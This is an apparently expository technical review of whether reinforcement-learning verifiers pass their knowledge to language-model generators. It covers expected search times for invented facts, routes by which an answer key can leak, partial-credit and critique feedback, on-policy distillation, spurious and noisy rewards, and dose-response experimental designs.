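For a three-digit code, the probability is 1.6% each time the question comes up, so the expected wait is 63 appearances. If each update uses 16 questions out of a thousand, a question takes about 3,900 updates to come up 63 times.

| | One-digit code | Three-digit code | Six-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected steps to first hit | 1.2 | 63 | 62,500 |
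| Share of facts hit within 3 steps | 99% | 4.7% | 0.005% |
| Steps until 95% of facts have had a hit | 2 | 188 | about 187,000 |

Finding a three-digit code by trial and error takes about a thousand rollouts, because the code contains about ten bits and each verdict carries only about a hundredth of a bit at one-in-a-thousand odds. If the model learns the codes at about this rate, the verifier's knowledge is reaching the generator, but only through trial and error. If it learns them much faster, there is a leak, meaning that information about the codes is reaching the generator by some route other than the verdicts.

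Fictional people with several attributes make the prediction easier to test, because some attributes, such as birthdate, have more possible values than others, such as major. A model trained on verdicts should learn a person's major long before their birthdate. The gap should be much smaller with supervised training, which shows the model both answers directly.

The formula assumes that the generator learns nothing from a wrong answer. This is true of standard GRPO, where a group of 16 wrong answers gives no learning signal. A learner that never repeated a failed code would need about 32 steps on average instead of 63. Methods that penalise wrong answers, like the one Chen and colleagues tried on failed questions, could gain some of that speed-up without any leak, so a twofold speed-up is no reason to suspect one.

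Real generators also give some answers more often than others. Suppose a model gives half of its answers to ten codes and spreads the rest evenly over the other 990. It will quickly find the few people who have one of those ten codes, but the average wait rises to about 123 steps. A few early hits are therefore normal, and the experimenter should track how many facts the model has found over time.

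### From the first hit to a learned fact

A hit only begins the learning. When one rollout out of 16 is right, GRPO weights it by about +3.9 and each wrong one by about −0.26. How far this raises the answer's probability depends on the learning rate and the network. A three-digit code would take about 130 steps on average to reach 50% if every step with a hit doubled its probability, and close to 400 if every such step raised it by a fifth. Updates on other questions could also erase part of the gain between hits, so learning more slowly than the formula predicts does not rule out injection.

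Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes training needs in a small artificial world. They trained networks from scratch on nine million text games in which an agent must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The key usually opens the chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. Because the researchers had written all the training games, they could control how rarely the base model would try the hammer.

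They then trained the models with GRPO and rewarded them for getting out of the room. Before each run, they calculated how many groups of attempts should contain at least one successful switch to the other tool. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. When the original games had shown the switch in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it on the standard budget. Training made the switch a quarter to a half rarer in those runs, because it kept rewarding use of the key. When the rate was one in 232 and the budget was four or eight times larger, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

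The figure of 35 doesn't apply to locker codes, because switching tools is a single habit that works for all nine obstacles in the test. Of 210 runs, 53 learned it for all nine, 138 for none and only 19 for some. Knowing one person's locker code doesn't help a model guess another's, so a model without a leak should learn the codes one at a time. If accuracy rises for most people at once, the model has probably found a pattern that they share.

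The puzzle results also suggest how to use a fixed number of rollouts. Groups of 4 or 16 attempts led to success in nine of ten runs, but groups of 256 in only one of ten, because extra successes in the same group added little. Splitting a run's rollouts across eight restarts from the base model reduced the success rate from nine in ten to three in ten. For invented facts, too, it makes sense to use moderately sized groups, return to the same questions often and continue a run rather than restart it.

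Training can also make the right answer rarer when the facts are invented. If the model is rewarded early for answering "417" to one question, the shared weights may lead it to give that answer to every question and stop finding the other codes. The experimenter should track how many different answers each group of rollouts contains. If a run fails and its rollouts all gave the same few codes, the search stopped, but the result doesn't show whether a wider search would have injected the facts.

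### How the key can leak

The simplest leak is a list of answer options in the prompt. With four options, almost every group of 16 would contain the right answer, so the search would take little more than one step. The model could still learn real facts this way, but the expected wait has to be calculated with N = 4.

The type of answer also narrows the search. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, the alternatives for the author of a made-up book include "lutheran" alongside real writers. A model is unlikely to name a religious denomination as an author, so it effectively chooses among fewer answers than the list contains. Random codes avoid this problem as long as the prompt states the format and every code in that format is equally likely to be right.

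Long responses are another risk when the verifier only checks whether the right answer appears somewhere in the text. If the generator lists 20 different codes in every response, the expected wait falls from 63 steps to fewer than four. The prompt should ask for one code, and the verifier should reject any response that contains more than one.

Uneven answer frequencies can produce gains without any knowledge of individuals. If 30% of the people had the code 417, a model that learned to always give that answer would score 30%. Using each code exactly once can also produce such gains. Once the model has found the codes of 500 people, only 500 codes are left for the rest, and a model that avoided the used ones would search twice as fast. The experimenter can prevent both problems by drawing each person's code independently and uniformly.

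A verifier can also reveal more than whether an answer is correct. A judge's comment that the code begins with 4 rules out nine tenths of the possibilities. Partial credit for each correct digit lets the generator find the three digits separately, with ten options for each, instead of searching a thousand codes. A simple program can check whether two codes match exactly, so the test doesn't need a language model as judge or partial credit. If the generator can run programs or open files, the key must also be stored where the generator can't reach it.

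An experimenter can detect many of these leaks before training begins. Sixteen rollouts for each of a thousand people give 16,000 answers, of which about 16 should be right by chance. If 40 were right, that would be strong evidence that the generator already has some information about the key.

### What experiments have found

No published experiment seems to fully implement this design on a language model. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a call for community projects, proposes something close to it, an "RL memory test" in which a model must learn a random sequence of numbers from rewards. The test would compare how fast the model learns with the company's theoretical estimate of about one bit per rollout.

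In the closest language-model experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on 731 rare, real facts from PopQA. They call this controlled knowledge injection, but their main results are scores on other facts, so those scores measure recall. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same pattern, with 7.05% after GRPO and 0.64% after supervised training.

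The training schedule makes much injection unlikely unless the answers were easy to guess. Each question received 16 rollouts in each of three passes, for a total of 48. If a question had a thousand equally likely answers, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of earning even one reward. But 161 of the 731 questions asked for a genre. If a genre question had 20 plausible answers, 48 guesses would have included the right one 91% of the time. Detecting whether the model learned the rare facts would therefore require counting results separately for each relation.

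The same arithmetic suggests how this training could improve recall without teaching the facts it rewarded. If all 731 facts had had a thousand equally likely answers, about 34 groups in the whole run would have contained a hit. About 34 facts would have been rewarded roughly once each, and nearly 700 never. But those 34 hits could all have reinforced the same general habit, such as searching memory before answering. In the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, about that many successes gave even odds of learning a shared habit, though the number could be quite different for a large language model.

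Yang and colleagues also used real facts, so the rising rewards in their training runs can't show whether the model learned facts that only the verifier knew. They conclude that this kind of training works only if the model can occasionally produce an answer, and the search calculation implies the same. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) combines invented facts with reinforcement learning, but its purpose is to improve reasoning. It trains models on fictional worlds and tests them on new ones, so its results can't show whether the models kept the facts of the old worlds.

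*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, describes a toy version of the test in which a small neural network learned a fact available only to the verifier. The network always received the same input and had to output one randomly chosen value out of N. The blogger compared supervised training with training on a right-or-wrong reward, using ten runs for each condition. The table gives the number of episodes before the network learned the value.

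| Possible values | Supervised | Right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 |

Random guessing takes N attempts on average to find the value once, so the network learned it soon after a first hit would be expected. The network needed more than N episodes at every size, and each additional possible value added about 1.2 episodes. These results don't support the post's suggestion that the network did slightly better than random search. The post fits a curve in which the number of episodes grows as N to the power 0.89, but a small fixed overhead, which matters most at N = 10, would explain that exponent. Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty, since the average of ten such waits has a standard error of about a third of its value.

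A third condition rewarded the network for getting close to the value. The network took 7,004 episodes to succeed at N = 10 and didn't succeed within 10,000 at the larger sizes. The post attributes this to the network collecting partial credit without finding the answer. The post mentions 60 runs in total, although ten runs in each of nine conditions would make 90. The results are best treated as an illustration of the search calculation. The network had a single fact to learn and no earlier knowledge that could help or interfere.

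The blogger then tried the task on a language model with one billion parameters, training LoRA add-ons of different sizes. Only 3 of 120 runs converged. The blogger attributes this to the set-up, including a low learning rate and a limit of 500 episodes. With 100 possible values, 500 varied guesses would almost certainly include the right one, so too few correct guesses probably wasn't the main problem. None of the supervised runs converged. The model failed to learn the value even when it was trained directly on the answer, so the failure of the reward runs is no evidence that a model can't learn a fact from verdicts.

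## What changes when the verifier scores partial answers or explains its verdict?

In a test with secret locker codes, partial credit for each correct digit leaks the code by letting the generator find the digits one at a time. In ordinary use, developers give detailed feedback on purpose, because a generator learns more from it than from right-or-wrong verdicts on whole answers. That detail also lets more of the verifier's knowledge reach the generator.

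Suppose a verifier stores a secret eight-letter name, and the generator has no information about it. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible names. If the verifier checks only whole names, the generator needs about 104 billion guesses on average. If the verifier also checks the beginnings of names, the generator can try A, B, C and so on until the verifier accepts a first letter, then keep that letter and start on the second. Each position takes at most 26 guesses, so 208 guesses are always enough.

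The name contains 37.6 bits whether the verifier judges beginnings or only whole names, and each verdict is a yes or a no in both cases. A verdict on a beginning provides about a third of a bit on average, compared with less than a billionth of a bit for a verdict on a whole name. All the generator's knowledge of the name came from the verifier, even though the generator produced every letter.

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a monkey at a typewriter to describe the cases in between. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of characters between verdicts. The eight-letter name takes at most 2,704 queries with a verdict after every two letters, and at most about 914,000 with a verdict after every four.

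### What a perfect judge of beginnings must know

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result for verifiers that check partial answers. Its verifier accepts the beginning of an answer exactly when some ending would make the whole answer valid. In the simplest example, the generator writes a random string of D zeros and ones, and only the string of all zeros is valid. Sampling whole strings until one passes takes 2ᴰ·D generator calls on average. Sampling one token at a time, and redrawing each token the verifier rejects, takes an average of 2D calls. For a string of 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

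With a vocabulary of V tokens, V·D queries are always enough, which gives the figure of 208 for the secret name. This assumes that the verifier is never wrong and that the generator gives every valid answer a nonzero probability.

A verifier that reliably judges partial answers may have to solve the problem itself. Botta and colleagues consider the task of choosing weights from a list so that they add up exactly to a target. Like a Hamiltonian cycle, such a set is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find in large cases. To judge a partial selection, the verifier has to determine whether some of the remaining weights add up to the difference, which is the same problem with a shorter list. A generator that succeeds with this help may have contributed only random proposals.

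### Steering with a learned verifier

In practice, the verifier that scores partial answers is usually a trained scoring model. The generator proposes a token, the scoring model rates the text so far, and the system keeps the token or goes back. In the version Botta and colleagues tested, the system responds to a low score by erasing the last few tokens and rewriting them with the generator's most probable choices, up to a fixed number of times.

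They first tried this on a small transformer that completes strings of nested brackets. On 10,000 new prompts of an unfamiliar kind, steering reduced wrong completions from about 462 to 200. The scoring model was a single layer that read the generator's hidden state and was trained on fewer than 900 labelled strings. Much of the information needed to spot a mistake was therefore already in the generator, as with the probe that Gekhman and colleagues used to select answers.

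In the second test, CodeLlama, a programming model, wrote test cases for a simple function. The share that were correct and not repeats rose from 66.0% to 71.4% with the scoring model's ratings. With random ratings, it was 66.3%, which suggests that erasing and rewriting text doesn't help by itself. But the gap between real and random ratings is less than two standard errors.

More frequent verdicts can hurt when the scoring model makes mistakes. In the granularity experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about four points higher on MATH-500 when a small scoring model checked every third step of its reasoning instead of every step. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best with a verdict on every step. A strong generator can write several correct steps without a check, so frequent checks may mostly give the scoring model more chances to discard good work by mistake.

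### Separating a critique from the extra attempts

A generator that receives a written critique also gets another attempt, sees its earlier answer and learns that it was wrong, so any improvement may not come from the critique's content. To isolate the effect of the content, experimenters can compare three arms with equal numbers of attempts. In the first, the generator gets the full critique. In the second, it learns only that it was wrong. In the third, it starts afresh each time, and a checker that makes no mistakes picks out any right answer. If critiques do no better than fresh attempts, their content added little.

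*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports an early version of this experiment. GPT-4 received 100 problems of each of four kinds, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. The problems included the Game of 24, where the model must use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24, and Blocksworld, where it must plan how to stack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of planning problem with unfamiliar names. The table gives the percentage solved.

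| Task | One attempt | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told every error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. That fits three of the tasks, where the differences between kinds of feedback are small enough to be chance, but not Blocksworld. There, accuracy rose to 87% when the verifier named the first error, compared with 60% when it only rejected the answer and 68% with 15 fresh attempts.

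In both versions of Blocksworld, the verifier named the first action that could not be carried out and the condition it violated. This feedback helped GPT-4 only when the actions had familiar names. It was equally informative in both versions, so the difference must come from how well GPT-4 could use it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) has different models revise the same draft using the same exact report, so any difference between their revisions comes from the generators.

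Newer experiments vary the information given to the critic. *Seq@K* (2026) includes a benchmark, DKR, that grades each answer against a list of criteria. Retrying after a bare rejection, or after a critique from a critic without the list, fixed about as many failed criteria as retrying independently. Retrying after a critique from a critic with the list fixed many more, so those critiques must have passed on some of the list's contents.

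On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with rejections without explanations than with the same number of independent attempts, while two other models changed by at most 3.3 points. The rejections didn't include instructions for fixing the programs, so Sonnet must have worked out the faults itself.

Feedback can also help by keeping a model working. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 20 algorithms. Without feedback, the model's answers became shorter from round to round, and its recovery rate was 20.5%. The rate was 30.1% when the model checked its own work and 36.6% when a much stronger model was the verifier. Coverage was 50% in all three conditions. Self-checking adds no outside knowledge, yet it produced about 60% of the improvement seen with the stronger verifier, so most of the benefit didn't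 depend on the stronger model's knowledge.

In program repair, combining different kinds of feedback can help more than giving each alone. *FLARE* (2026) gives the generator the results of running its program and the line that probably contains the fault. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy was 50.3% with the results alone, 50.9% with the suspicious line alone and 54.9% with both.

The arms should also use the same amount of compute, because answering, critiquing and revising means generating three pieces of text instead of one. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that its critique and revision cycles used compute more efficiently than sampling three times as many independent answers.

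### Training on critiques

Critiques can also be used in training. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with critiques of its answers from a Qwen3 model about 30 times larger. After each critique, Llama tried again. One method trained it to give the improved answer on its first try, and another trained it to predict the critique. Llama was then tested on a single attempt without feedback.

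On puzzles about who is lying, accuracy was 6% before training, 37% after ordinary GRPO, 80% with the first method and 88% with the second. On MATH-500, the gains over ordinary GRPO were smaller, at two to four points with one set of training problems and four to eight with another. The first method did worse when the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered.

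The critic had no answer key, but a larger model can often work out the answer. In one example, Llama had to find the shortest route through a grid and replied that no route existed. The critique listed every square on a correct route, and Llama then gave that route. When trained with GRPO alone, the model had come to reply that no route existed whatever the grid, so it no longer found routes that training could reward.

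A route through one grid doesn't solve another, so the gains on new puzzles probably reflect a more general method. The same critique recommended one such method, checking all four directions from every square visited. Llama may already have known how to do this, or the larger model may have taught it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Having Llama write the critiques itself would help, because that would remove the larger model's knowledge.

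### Verdict or instruction?

*From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) makes it easier to separate the verifier's verdicts from its advice. In its system, VeriGen-C, GPT-5.4 writes a C program and a formal specification of what the program should do. The proof tool Frama-C tries to prove that the program meets the specification, and the system allows up to eight rounds of repair. A result counts as a success only if the proof goes through and the specification captures some of the original request. The table gives success rates in percent.

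| Version | HumanEval-X | FM-Bench | LiveCodeBench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 44.5 | 80.0 | 58.7 |
| Without supplied verification knowledge | 13.4 | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| Without diagnosis of failed proofs | 23.8 | 12.9 | 26.9 |
| Single attempt | 5.5 | 44.3 | 6.5 |

The supplied knowledge is a fixed set of rules for writing programs that Frama-C can prove, such as using simple loops and naming the counters that the specification refers to. Removing the rules while keeping the proof tool and the repair loop cut success by 31.1, 35.7 and 33.8 points, so these drops measure the effect of instruction rather than verdicts. When the rules were absent, the verdicts and the division of the work into stages together added 8 points over a single attempt on HumanEval-X, 18 on LiveCodeBench Lite and none on FM-Bench.

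The rules might have given GPT-5.4 new information or only prompted it to use information it had already learned. Frama-C's manual is public, so the second is quite possible. An experimenter could test this by having GPT-5.4 write its own rules in advance, without access to the manual.

Without the diagnosis, the system responded to every failed proof by rewriting the program and the specification together. On FM-Bench, Frama-C still proved 58 of the 70 programs, compared with 61 for the full system, but only 9 counted as successes. Most of the other specifications had become too weak to describe the task. Removing the diagnosis also changed the repair procedure, so the result doesn't show how much the diagnosis alone contributed.

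### When a teacher scores every token

On-policy distillation gives the most detailed feedback. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies probabilities for the next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The feedback on one answer can carry far more than one bit because it includes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

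In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) measured what the student learns. The facts were 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. The student had learned 20 tables and could use them in a simple sequence of steps. One teacher also knew the other five tables. Another knew only the original 20 but could solve problems with branches, which require storing one result while computing another.

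On average across four models, students of the first teacher learned few of its facts, answering 13.1% of questions about the new tables, compared with 0.03% for a control whose teacher had nothing to add. Students of the second teacher did learn its skill, solving 79.1% of problems with unfamiliar branching patterns, compared with 0.7% for the control.

The explanation for this lies in how training used the teacher's probabilities, not in a shortage of information. The five new tables contain about 1,700 bits, and the teacher's probabilities point to the right digit at every lookup. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, which averages the disagreement between student and teacher over tokens the student would choose. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, which averages over tokens the teacher would choose, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54%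 for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made almost no difference.

Reverse KL is weakest at correcting confident mistakes. Suppose the student gives the right digit a probability of 0.1% and one wrong digit the rest, while the teacher gives the right digit 99%. The first update then raises the right digit's score about 86 times as much under forward KL as under reverse KL. This is because the reverse KL update is proportional to the student's own probability for that digit, the same factor that holds back rare tokens in the analysis by Yao and colleagues. If the student spread its guesses evenly over all ten digits, the two updates would differ by less than a factor of two.

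Tang and Yang found a similar contrast with real questions. They trained a teacher on 809 facts from 2026, and it then scored 84.6% on them. Reverse-KL distillation left the student at 9.6%, slightly below its starting score of 11.3%. With a mathematics teacher, the student improved from 17.4% to 23.9% on 201 competition problems, a gain of 13 problems. The facts teacher also raised the mathematics score by four problems, so some of the gain from the mathematics teacher may be due to chance or to distillation in general.

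Facts can pass from teacher to student in other set-ups. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the student itself, with extra material in its prompt, as the teacher. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Its accuracy without the material rose from 0% to 89%, and to 98% on questions that used the new facts indirectly. Teacher and student shared the same stored knowledge, so the new facts must have come from the prompt, which makes this a case of knowledge injection. Shenfeld and colleagues present their method with reverse KL but note that forward KL worked best in practice, which may reconcile their result with that of Tang and Yang.

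### Logging what the verifier sends

Before crediting a gain to the generator, an experimenter should log everything the verifier sends, including scores, critiques, instructions and a teacher's token probabilities, and then test whether the answer can be recovered from that log alone.

A verdict means little without the attempt it refers to, so the log has to include both. It should stop just before the first right answer, because showing an accepted answer would reveal the fact. One copy of a model that lacks the fact reads this log and answers the question. Another copy answers after reading the same attempts with the verifier's messages removed. If the first copy does better, the messages contained information about the answer. For the secret name, a log of a thousand rejected whole names still leaves about 209 billion possibilities, while a log of verdicts on the beginnings of names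 may leave only the last letter to guess.

Searching the log for the answer's exact wording can miss a critique that gives the answer in another form. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a filter that removes feedback containing the reference answer if the student's solution did not already contain it. That filter would catch a critique that states the answer outright, but it would miss the critique of Llama's grid puzzle, which listed squares by their coordinates when the expected answer was a list of moves.

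General advice needs a further check, because rules like those in VeriGen-C don't contain the answer to any particular question. The experimenter can give a fresh copy of the base model the log from one set of questions and test it on another set. If the copy improves, the log contains advice that helps on other questions, though the copy may already have known that advice and only needed a reminder.

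If an answer can be recovered from the log, the verifier could have supplied it, but the generator did not necessarily learn it that way. Tang and Yang's student models received the right digits throughout training and still learned few of them under reverse KL. When an answer is recoverable from the log, the experimenter also needs to know how often the base model gave that answer before any feedback.

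## Does the gain grow with what the verifier knows?

An experimenter can see from a log what a verifier could have passed on, but not whether its knowledge made any difference. To measure that, the experimenter can vary how much the verifier knows and check whether the gain changes, while keeping the generator, the questions and the amount of training the same in every run. Drug trials work the same way when they give groups of patients different doses.

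A dose-response curve plots the gain against the dose. If the generator learns the facts from the verdicts, the gain on those facts should rise roughly in proportion to the dose, because it can learn at most 60% of the facts from a key with 60% of its answers right. If the generator already held the facts, the gain should depend much less on the dose.

Answer keys give the finest control over what the verifier knows, since the experimenter can replace any share of the entries with wrong ones. A judge can work with or without reference documents, and a reward model can be larger or smaller, or be trained on data that includes or omits the tested facts. Changing the reward model can affect more than its factual knowledge, because a larger model may also interpret answers more accurately. A correct answer key that covers only some of the facts best isolates the effect of knowledge.

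### A key for half of the facts

In the half-key design, the experimenter divides the facts at random and gives the verifier the answers to one half. Training uses questions about that half, and the test includes questions about both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy rises from 20% to 38% on the half with answers and from 20% to 34% on the other half. The verifier had no answers for the other half, so about 14 of the 18 points didn't depend on its knowing the particular fact. The other 4 points appeared only on facts for which the verifier had answers.

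Even those 4 points may not be injection, because training also reinforces right answers that the generator already gave occasionally. The 14 points could include better guessing as well as better recall, as in any test on held-out facts.

Dividing the facts at random keeps one half from being systematically easier, but the halves can still differ by chance. With 1,000 facts in each half, the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 2.1 points, so the difference could be an accident. With 5,000 in each half, the standard error falls to just under 1 point. The experimenter can also train a second model with the halves swapped, so every fact is covered once and uncovered once.

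### Rewards with no knowledge behind them

The weakest possible verifier knows nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, replacing the answer key with worse and worse substitutes. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
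| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no mathematical information, yet it produced nearly three quarters of the gain from the correct answer key. The wrong-answer run is a less clean comparison because it used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so the questions changed along with the answer key.

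Much of the gain came from a change of style. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python." added 15 points without any training.

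The starting score was also low for this model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% without the official chat template, higher than the 70.8% the model reached here with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers of this kind, arguing that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves alone.

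Other model families responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong rewards, and OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only with the correct key. A verifier's knowledge can therefore matter a great deal for one generator and very little for another. On AIME 2025, even Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed by only −0.4 to +4.5 points with rewards other than the correct key. Contamination may explain part of the contrast with older tests.

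Random rewards can change a model systematically, even though under GRPO the random pushes cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the cap on each update, which stops a token from being pushed further once its probability has moved 20% from its starting value. A token that starts at 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, but one that starts at 85% never does, because its limit would be 102%. The cap therefore cuts short upward pushes on rare tokens, and the model drifts towards its most common behaviour, which helps if that behaviour is good. Without the cap, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by luck.

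*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It attributes the gains to the strength of the model, since a model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues found that strength can't fully explain the gains either. They took two versions of OLMo 2 7B from nearby points in its original training and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier version wrote the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version wrote them, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later version 13.7. Since both versions trained on the same data, the difference in gains must come from the models.

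The individual runs varied widely around those averages. With the earlier version's answers, the best of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the other 15 gained less than half a percentage point on average. Picking the best run by its test score uses an answer key, so the dose is no longer zero but four bits, the information needed to choose one run out of 16.

### Noisy verdicts and wrong keys

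Most studies of intermediate doses vary the verifier's error rate, and their results seem to conflict because they use different kinds of error. A verifier that reports the opposite of the truth at random 20% of the time still has every correct answer. Each verdict carries at most 0.28 bits of information instead of one, but if the verifier judged the same answer five times, the majority verdict would be right 94% of the time. By contrast, a wrong entry in an answer key permanently removes the correct answer and rewards one particular wrong answer instead.

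In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming tasks and tested it on 90 others. The score was the average share of unit tests passed, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Training with correct verdicts raised it from 0.49 to 0.89. In the noisy runs, they reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of rollouts. The score stayed within 0.01 of 0.89 with up to 20% of groups reversed, was 0.02 lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The margins of error allow for larger losses, up to about 0.03 at 20%.

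The model still learns because the reversals only partly cancel the normal pushes. Reversing a whole group turns every push into its opposite, so if this happens with probability p, the average push shrinks to 1 − 2p of its normal size, which is 60% when p is 20% and 20% when p is 40%. Even at 40%, the reversals mostly hurt reliability. With one attempt, 75.6% of programs passed all their tests, against 81.4% after clean training, but with 16 attempts the two models did equally well.

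When false positives and false negatives differ, the corresponding factor is

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate),

which is the difference between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested different values of J on programming with Qwen2.5-3B, with five runs per setting. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, accuracy was 20.8% with perfect verdicts. At J = 0.3 it was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. J is therefore a useful summary, though not a complete one.

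The survey also describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues that tested tolerance of noisy rewards. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and to 75.9% when none were. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model before any training, so a good part of that gain probably came from learning to present answers properly. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

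Accuracy falls further when more of the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the wrong answers used in *Spurious Rewards* and found that 16.4% of the data had to be removed, mostly because answers marked wrong were acceptable. Some problems had several right answers, and the checker had missed other right answers because of their format. After cleaning the data, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different shares of wrong entries. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the entries were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

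When every entry in the answer key was wrong, the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, or slightly worse. A correct key thus added roughly nine points beyond the gain from learning the format. The test problems were not in the key, so correct verdicts must have taught the model which methods tend to succeed, not the answers. If scores on held-out questions rise with the key's accuracy, that shows only that the verifier's knowledge was useful for training.

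The wrong entries also came from the model's own frequent mistakes, so the model earned 149% more reward on them than on the correct key and had little reason to explore. When Zhu and Kang used random integers as the key instead, the model ended up 7 to 28 points below where it had started.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions from a public training set and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original.

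### Separating missing knowledge from noise

A verifier that knows less also makes more mistakes, and this is the main confound in dose-response experiments. If the gain shrinks when a verifier loses access to its reference documents, the verifier may have lost facts that it used to pass on, or its verdicts may have become a weaker training signal.

Plesner and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind by replacing the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters, 0.704 with a judge of four billion, and 0.900 with real tests. The larger judge therefore produced 93% of the gain that real tests did, and the smaller one 53%. The difference in gain can't be attributed to knowledge, because each figure comes from a single run and the judges also differed in accuracy, in the kinds of mistake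 they made and presumably in what they knew about programming.

To control for noise, the experimenter measures the uninformed judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, then reverses the informed judge's verdicts at random until both of the two judges' error rates match. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gain is 12 points with the informed judge, 10 with the informed judge plus noise, and 6 with the uninformed judge. Noise then accounts for 2 of the 6 lost points, and the other 4 are due to some other difference in the uninformed judge, most plausibly the missing facts.

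The control should match the pattern of the uninformed judge's errors as well as their rates. At the same 10% error rate, Plesner and colleagues' model reached about 0.89 when errors affected a whole group of rollouts together, but 0.85 to 0.86 when they affected rollouts individually. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A judge that lacks a fact will tend to make the same mistake throughout a group, so the control's errors should also apply to whole groups. They should fall on different questions in each pass through the data and therefore average out over time, while the uninformed judge keeps making mistakes about the same facts.

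An uninformed verifier also tends to make more mistakes on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The control should therefore match the error rates separately for easy and hard questions.

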